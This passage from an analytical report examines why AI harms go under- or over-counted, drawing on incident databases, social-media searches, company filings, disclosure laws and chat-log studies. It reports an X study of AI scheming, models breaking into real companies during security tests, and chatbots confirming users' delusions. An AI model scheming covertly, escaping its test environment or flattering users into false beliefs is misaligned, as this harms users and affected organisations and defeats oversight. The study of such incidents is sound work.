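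Children's experiences reach the databases even less directly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from a similar collection called AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The researchers warn against concluding that these harms outweigh slower ones such as dependency, which are probably undercounted.

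Some slow harms do appear. The researchers classified 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, the most common type of psychological harm in the collection. But a slow harm may go unreported until it leads to a sudden outcome. In one case, a fourteen-year-old boy spent months in an intense relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, a companion app, and then died by suicide. The study classifies this as loss of life because it codes harms by their reported outcome. Children who had similar relationships and survived would probably not appear in any of the three collections.

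Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms reported all 1,331 cases, and none includes the child's own account. An adult therefore had to notice each harm and consider it serious, and the cases may not reflect what children themselves consider harmful.

The claim that slow harms are undercounted is an inference from how news coverage works. The researchers had no separate count of children who depend on chatbots, so they could not measure the undercount. The inference is still reasonable, and it fits the hospital studies, in which staff reported falls far more reliably than infections.

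### Duplicates, general articles and allegations

Incident totals can also be too high. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for American cases. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left 1 case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The raw count rose almost tenfold while the number of separate cases only tripled, so the number of entries per case grew from 8 to about 26. There are too few cases for the exact ratios to mean much, but they show that a trend in raw entries can greatly overstate the growth in cases. The four-day window probably explains part of the rise in entries per case. A death may lead to a news story in one month, a lawsuit in another and a long analysis a year later, and the software may file each as a new event.

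Counting entries can also greatly understate the number of harms when an entry is based on a general article. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the AIID's twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 described. The estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of these instances came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas.

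The AIID's editors have struggled to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some of their children ended up in foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate one, and it is unclear when the incident began or ended. Popular chatbots create a similar difficulty, since even a small error rate can affect thousands of people separately. The editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

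Critics also object that databases include unproven claims. The AIID's definition covers *alleged* harm, and some allegations will be false or exaggerated, but a stricter rule would also exclude real cases. One entry concerns AI-generated nude images of pupils at a high school in New Jersey. Richards and colleagues note that the police had recovered no images, although some pupils and staff had reportedly seen them in private group chats. Requiring proof would exclude this case and many others in which the evidence is private or deleted.

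Overcounting and undercounting can happen in the same database. If false allegations are ignored and each entry concerns one harm, then:

entries ÷ actual harms = share of harms known × entries per known harm

Duplicate entries add to the count only for harms that journalists covered, so a collection can contain many duplicates and still undercount harms. Suppose a collection captures 1% of the harms of a certain kind and holds eight entries for each. Its total is 8% of the true number. Even with 26 entries per captured harm, the total would be too low if the collection captured fewer than 1 in 26 harms, or roughly 4%.

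Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is likely true of common, quiet harms, but the argument is weaker for rare, dramatic ones. If newspapers covered every fatal crash involving a driverless taxi, a single duplicate would push the database's total above the true number. Analysts who want a lower bound for such harms have to remove the duplicates first.

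### A search for AI scheming on X

Researchers can look beyond the news by searching places where people describe their own experiences. *Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for signs of AI systems scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their users or developers did not intend. The researchers collected posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI along with a term suggesting deception or shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation, so the researchers had some evidence to examine.

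| Stage of the search | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. The stronger model's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Duplicates were again a problem, as 112 of the 895 posts concerned a single viral story. To merge duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar descriptions, combined groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days, and then reviewed the larger groups one by one.

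An incident could count towards the 698 if the system's behaviour was either covert or contrary to what its user wanted; it did not have to be both. Of these incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, meaning that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Some screenshots may also be fake, although the scoring instructions penalised posts that looked like jokes or promotion.

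The AIID held only a small fraction of these incidents. For this kind of behaviour, the search is direct evidence of a gap that researchers could only infer from audits of the database. Few of the incidents involved the deaths or human drama that attract journalists.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the initial check rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including more capable models, wider use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and changes in what people choose to post. Raw counts like theirs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

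The search was active, but it could find only what people had chosen to publish. X attracts many technology professionals, so AI tools for programmers are probably overrepresented, while uses in health care, education and government are probably underrepresented. People are more likely to post about dramatic behaviour, and less technical users may not realise that what they have seen is unusual. The researchers believe the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal records.

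Searching users' online posts can recover some unreported harms, because a user who would never contact an incident database may still post a screenshot. It cannot find unrecognised harms, since the user has to notice that something went wrong. It also misses harms hidden in averages, unless the people affected notice the problem and post about it.

### Complaints about AI on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, searched Reddit for AI harms of any kind. They selected 1,000 forums where a high proportion of posts concerned such harms, and collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that appeared to describe harm from AI and sorted them into 12 broad categories with 47 subcategories.

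The definition of harm was much wider than in an incident database. It included distress about what AI might do in the future, and 45% of the selected posts fell at least partly into a category for user frustration and dissatisfaction, which covered many routine product complaints. So the total of 575,000 is not comparable with the 1,600 incidents in the AIID.

The 575,000 posts the model selected also include many errors. Two researchers checked 100 posts, half selected by the model and half rejected. Only 70% of the selected posts described harm from AI, so the true number among the 575,000 may be closer to 400,000. The model found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample, but that figure depends on the equal split, and in the full collection the model rejected about 5.1 million posts. The results imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If about 2% of all rejected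 posts were relevant, the model missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single post.

Even so, the search found harms that seldom make the news individually. The largest group of posts in the bias and unfairness category came from delivery drivers, data labellers and other gig workers who described the algorithms that set their pay as unpredictable or manipulative. Other people complained about software that interviews and scores job applicants without revealing its criteria or making allowances for disabilities.

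About 8,500 posts described grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues point out that these effects became visible within days. Searching forum posts can therefore reveal some harms that averages hide, because a small group of distressed users can stand out on a forum while barely affecting a product's total use. The posts do not show how large that group is, since most chatbot users never write about the product on Reddit.

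The method reaches unreported harms for the same reason as the search of X, and Reddit's anonymity may encourage people to describe private matters. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues did not test how well the language model handled other languages. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing. The researchers' categories fully covered 13 of the 24 AI risks on an expert list, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. People seldom complain about harms they cannot connect with a particular product or with their own lives, so the method misses most unrecognised harms.

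### Pooling reports about one system

Social media can work as an informal reporting system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on X, and the company reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this problem was unusually easy to publicize because it seemed to affect everyone and a screenshot could be funny or infuriating. Around the same time, Reddit threads described people who had developed delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of those cases had been going on for weeks, but they did not lead to a similarly decisive response.

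Dai and colleagues propose a formal way for people affected by a particular AI system to report bad experiences with it, without relying on a complaint going viral. An administrator would pool the reports and look for patterns, some of which would lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or gathering evidence for a discrimination case. Because all the reports would concern the same system, they would be easier to compare than the assorted news events in an incident database.

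Their model is the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers analysed the pooled reports only later, and found that the extra risk appeared limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner.

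The same approach could uncover harms from AI that are hidden in averages. For any group of people affected by a system:

relative rate of reports = relative rate of harm × relative willingness to report

Here "relative" means compared with the average for everyone affected. Suppose people from one district make up 10% of a lender's applicants but send 30% of the complaints about its scoring model, so their complaint rate is three times the average. If an analyst can safely assume that harmed applicants from this district are at most twice as willing to complain as the average harmed applicant, their rate of harm is at least 1.5 times the average. An earlier method by Dai and colleagues for detecting unfair treatment relies on similar assumptions about how much reporting can vary.

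The calculation can also miss a serious problem. If applicants from the district suffered three times the average rate of harm but were only a third as likely to complain, they would send 10% of the complaints and the calculation would show no problem. This is a real danger, since the studies of patients who report drug reactions suggest that people with more education are more likely to report.

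The choice of administrator also matters. A lender knows who its applicants are and can change its own model, but it may ignore an unwelcome result. An outside organisation can involve lawyers or the press, but it may know little beyond what the reports contain, and it cannot calculate a relative rate without knowing the make-up of all applicants.

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, but they describe narrower projects that successfully pooled individual experiences. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. The reports showed that YouTube's own recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for non-English speakers. No individual viewer could have discovered either pattern. YouTube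 responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

A reporting system could also recover unreported harms by giving people somewhere to send a complaint that no journalist would cover. It would be less able to recover unrecognised harms, because somebody must at least suspect a problem. Pooling reports can help people who are unsure, since they may recognise a bad experience as harm once they learn that others have had the same one. Other people may also notice a harm that the person affected does not. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed them to be a "chosen one" is unlikely to complain, but their partner might. Dai and colleagues discuss the option of accepting reports from users' friends and families.

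## Disclosure records: harms that someone knows of but does not report

A reporting system is of little use if the people who know about a harm would rather keep quiet. The developer of an AI system, the organisation using it, their employees and the victim may each know part of what happened. Reporting mostly benefits strangers, who may avoid the same harm later, while the downsides fall on the person or company that reports.

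### Lawsuits and the written record

Developers often have the best evidence about a failure because they hold the logs and employ the engineers who can find the cause. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that the companies most capable of understanding AI failures are the most reluctant to document them, because the records could be used against them in court. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so a claimant's lawyer could obtain a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone.

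The legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending its outcome. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides. McGregor had hoped companies would contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but eight years after work on the database began, they have not done so on the intended scale.

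Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws in their models. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm. An outside researcher with access to a company's files might therefore find many documents that describe incidents without labelling them as such.

McGregor recommends that companies record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Governments should start by collecting security incidents, because they have decades of experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities and this work faces less political resistance. They could add other harms later. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create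 a path to federal reporting.

The advice to companies could make products safer, but it would add little to public knowledge because it is partly meant to keep the records from becoming a liability. The advice to governments would give low priority to people wrongly refused a loan. McGregor's account of the incentives is plausible, but it includes no estimate of how many harms companies leave undocumented. But once lawsuits begin, they also force companies to reveal what they did write down.

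### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about serious risks and losses. Most American companies among them file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and notices of major events (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can be liable for misleading statements. If these filings described AI incidents, researchers could learn about incidents without relying on journalists.

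Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this with incidents that were already public. They started with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matched incidents. The researchers then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

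| Closest mention in the company's filings | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence, without a specific description of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related to the case. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194.

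Most of the seven disclosures involved money or legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after suspending its Cruise driverless taxis. Four of the seven appeared in passages about lawsuits, investigations or related liabilities. The filings disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

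A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the legal category, so the count of seven could be as low as five, depending on how those disagreements are resolved. Chincholikar and Chawla read the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents that seemed to have no disclosure, and found no disclosures that their search had missed. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would add roughly 20 disclosures and leave about nine in ten incidents undisclosed. Extending the search to 24 months added no disclosures.

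*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it happened. The study combined three incident databases and used language models to sort incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk. It found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after. For 950 of them, or half, the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

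This test is much easier to pass. Gemini's message telling Vidhay Reddy to die counts as covered because Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which counts as missed because no filing included a matching risk.

The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To check whether this could be chance, they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the social harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

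Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which is close to the result from the smaller study.

The main objection to both studies is that securities law requires companies to disclose only what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. One bad answer from a chatbot may be very serious for the user without affecting Alphabet's value. Both groups of researchers accept this, and neither accuses the companies of breaking the law.

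The objection rules out treating the missing 98% as evidence of concealment. It does not make the filings a better record of harm, because a company could obey the law and still mention almost none of the harms it caused to other people. Every incident in these studies had already reached a public database, so the studies cannot show how many harms companies know about and keep to themselves.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic. In the data from Allmendinger and colleagues, the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company that lists every conceivable risk will count as having disclosed the risk behind any incident.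 Where a company had already disclosed the relevant risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after the incident (45%) or reworded it without adding anything about that risk (44%).

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to Form 8-K, on the model of a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report material cyberattacks. This would produce faster and more specific reports, but a rule limited to material events would still leave out most harms to individuals. Allmendinger and colleagues favour requiring companies to disclose risks to the people they affect as well as to investors. They cite evidence from American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

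### Security tests that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The dates show how long such incidents can stay out of public view and how one disclosure can lead to others.

The first case became public because the victim noticed it. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent, though Willison (2026) notes that it did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. This could be true even if, as Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports, the discovery came only after the intrusion had been contained and the FBI informed.

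| Developer | When the incidents happened | How they came to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the attack | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | Anthropic reviewed old test records in July | 30 July |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Anthropic (a fourth incident) | January | Anthropic found more records in August | September |
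| Google (three incidents) | May | The outside tester says it told the relevant developers in late July | 18 September |

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review started on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the company's records for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

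The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while assembling records for an outside review. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

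Neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached knew about the company's incidents until late July, so a duty to report known incidents would have made no difference before then.

Google, by contrast, apparently knew about its three incidents for about seven weeks before the public did. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the company that ran the tests, said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It had contacted the affected companies, but according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, it thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. Engadget also reports that OpenAI later revealed another intrusion, which took place in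 May, into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

By the end of June, at least six of these incidents had taken place and the public knew of none of them. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden outbreak between July and September, even though the incidents began in January. Late reports of heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib had a similar effect on drug-safety data.

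Before Meta and Google confirmed their cases, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said that other top AI companies had probably had incidents that they had not detected or disclosed (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*).

The cases cannot be used to estimate what share of all incidents developers leave undisclosed. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside tester, and the same kind of mistake had left their models connected to the internet, so finding one incident showed where to look for the others. The incidents were also relatively easy to search for, because a model that reaches the internet leaves web addresses in its transcript, while a biased loan decision leaves no such obvious trace.

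### When the victim never learns that AI was involved

The organisation that uses an AI system may be the only party that knows both what the system recommended and what happened next. Reporting a harm might help it get a fault fixed, but could also bring complaints, lawsuits and awkward questions about why it bought the system.

When police don't disclose that they used facial recognition, even someone badly harmed by it may not know it was involved. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns possible matches. An officer may then show one of these photographs to a witness. If the witness picks it out, the case file can present the identification as the witness's own, without mentioning the software.

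In 2024 the Washington Post examined police records from 15 American states covering more than 1,000 investigations in which officers had used facial recognition. It found that police seldom told the people they arrested about the technology. In some reports, officers wrote only that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means". Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft in January 2020, found out that they had used it because a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong.

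Someone in Williams's position knows that the arrest was a mistake, but without the detective's remark, Williams could have blamed a careless witness, and no AI incident database would have had reason to include the case. The police know about the software but have little to gain by mentioning it, particularly if that would help the defence. By early 2025 the Post had counted eight wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how often police ran searches and how many defendants never learned of them.

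Courts can require disclosure. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition search that had led to him. But he already knew about the search, and a defendant who doesn't know that a search took place cannot easily ask for its details.

Company filings give mixed evidence on whether organisations that use AI are less open than those that build it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned of the relevant risk before 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied to others, but before 24% of incidents in which they just used the system. They suggest that users of AI may rely on general warnings about defective products. Chincholikar and Chawla found specific disclosures for two of the 14 incidents in which the company had only used the system, and no disclosures for the 58 in which it had only developed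 it. Their result rests on very few cases, and reclassifying one of them would make the pattern statistically insignificant.

### What employees risk

Employees often learn of a failure before anyone outside the company does, but they may lose their jobs if they reveal it. At AI companies, they can also stand to lose a lot of money. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after this became public in 2024.

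A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. An employee who sees an AI product harm people without clearly breaking a law may therefore have little protection.

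California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, now gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not cover a bank employee who notices that a credit model treats some customers unfairly, although other employment laws might.

McGregor argues that AI needs the "blameless" culture of aviation, where staff report mistakes because the purpose of reporting is to prevent the next one. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields showing that the number of recorded incidents can depend heavily on incentives and on whether people can report confidentially and without punishment. A company that introduced confidential, punishment-free reporting would probably record more incidents, even if its products had become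 no more dangerous.

### Fraud victims and opposing lawyers

Victims can also have good reasons to stay silent. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster may feel ashamed, expect no help and doubt that complaining will get the money back. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, analysed surveys of American fraud victims in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) and found that only 4.8% had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. That is an underreporting rate of about 95% and a multiplier of about 21. In England and Wales, official crime surveys have found that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the police or the national fraud reporting service, which implies a multiplier of more than seven.

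These figures cover fraud of every kind, so they give only a rough idea of how often people report scams that use AI. The surveys also miss victims who never realised they had been deceived. Even a reported scam may not be recorded as an AI incident. A victim who heard a relative's voice on the telephone may not know that software imitated it, and may report only a telephone call and a bank transfer.

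Invented legal citations are a useful contrast because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find them. Chatbots sometimes make up previous decisions when lawyers use them to prepare court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions that the passenger's lawyers had cited, and told the judge. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

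The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has collected more than 1,000 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Such errors are unusually easy to expose. Opponents can search public legal databases for a cited decision, and they gain an advantage by showing that it is fake. They can tell the judge, who may report the finding in a public ruling. A realistic citation to a nonexistent case is also strong evidence that someone used a chatbot.

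Even the record of court cases is incomplete, because an opponent without a lawyer may not check the citations, and a case may settle before anyone does. If the same invented decision appeared in a private letter of advice, there would be no opponent to check it. The large number of recorded court cases does not show that lawyers make more mistakes with AI than, say, accountants, since lawyers' mistakes are more likely to be seen by someone who benefits from finding them.

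### What reporting laws require

Lawmakers can change the incentives by making it an offence not to report a known harm. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now do this for some AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Where and how quickly | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | EU AI Office, without undue delay | August 2025 |
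| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | August 2026 in the original Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | State authorities, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

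Both European articles concern *serious incidents*, which the Act defines as failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, whatever their size. Organisations that use these systems must also tell the provider if they identify a serious incident.

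In principle, Article 73 could therefore cover discrimination like that in the Finnish credit case. When it will take effect is less certain, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. In October 2026, Chincholikar and Chawla described their results as a baseline from before mandatory reporting under the Act.

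The California law is much narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its *critical safety incidents* include death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law would not normally cover discriminatory lending, fraud with a cloned voice or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. State officials said it did not cover the intrusion into Hugging Face either.

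New York's law also concentrates on critical harms from the most advanced models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power does not account for what a system is allowed to do or where people use it. A smaller model with access to a company's computers may be more dangerous than a larger one that only answers questions. Developers cannot observe incidents involving models that anyone may download and run, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. They add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

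Adding a voluntary channel could catch some of the incidents below these thresholds. Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and they consider both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels in their advice on designing a reporting system for AI in the United States.

Even incidents that companies report may not reach the public. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports of serious incidents under the European Act go to the authorities. California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which should provide the first official counts under the state's law.

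Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also give it a reason not to look for incidents, since a company that never searches its logs has less to report. The European Act partly addresses this. Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents, and another article requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how their products perform in use. How much these duties reveal will depend on how thoroughly companies look for incidents.

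## Chat logs and experiments: harms that users do not recognise

Some people harmed by a chatbot believe that it helped them, so neither an easier complaint form nor a stricter reporting law would lead them to report the harm. Researchers therefore need evidence of harm that does not depend on the user's own judgment. They have looked for it in chat transcripts and in experiments that compare how an AI system affected people with what those people noticed.

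### A search of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for what they call *situational disempowerment*. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs above a forest they care about. Or the person might be short of time, ask the chatbot to write a comment for the public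 consultation, and submit one that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what a user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

| Kind of potential | How it arises | What counts as severe | Conversations with signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot's replies could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
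| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user does this systematically | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot | The user does this in many areas of life | 0.018% |

A small language model discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the potential for distortion in the rest on a four-step scale: none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

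Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

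In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who thought they were prophets or that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them. It usually endorsed beliefs the users already held and seldom invented new ones. Users tended to return for more confirmation, and in most groups of conversations the claims grew during the exchange. Some users acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, filing documents or confronting the supposed conspirators, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most users who adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

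In cases of action distortion, by contrast, the user typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and expressed regret. Some said that the message had not sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

### Good ratings from misled users

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues calculated the share of positive ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than the overall average.

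The ratings diverged once there were signs that a distortion had happened. Interactions in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, while those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments scored well below it. (Unlike the main sample, the rated sample contained some distorted value judgments.) A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear from users who regret a message they sent, but seldom from users who have come to believe in a conspiracy.

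Relying on negative ratings can make the more common of the two harms look like the rarer one. In the main sample, there were roughly 800 signs of false beliefs for every 300 signs of distorted actions. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 15% of the first group and 60% of the second (percentages invented for illustration). A company that reads only the negative ratings will then find 120 false beliefs and 180 distorted actions. To recover the true totals, it would have to multiply the first count by about 6.7 and the second by about 1.7.

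Ratings also matter because developers have used them to train models. Many train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and use its scores to improve the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick among them. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The model therefore neither filtered out such replies nor favoured them, although the users' ratings might suggest that it would favour them.

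The ratings differ partly because of how the researchers identified the cases. They could detect false beliefs while users still held them, but most misguided actions only after users had changed their minds. The evidence for a distorted action or value judgment often included the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to give a poor rating. A user who sent Claude's message, damaged a friendship and never connected the two would have left no such evidence. The low ratings therefore do not show that people generally notice when a chatbot leads them to act against their values.

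### Errors in the count

The classifier's ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because on a four-step scale a program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it whenever the conversation was not severe.

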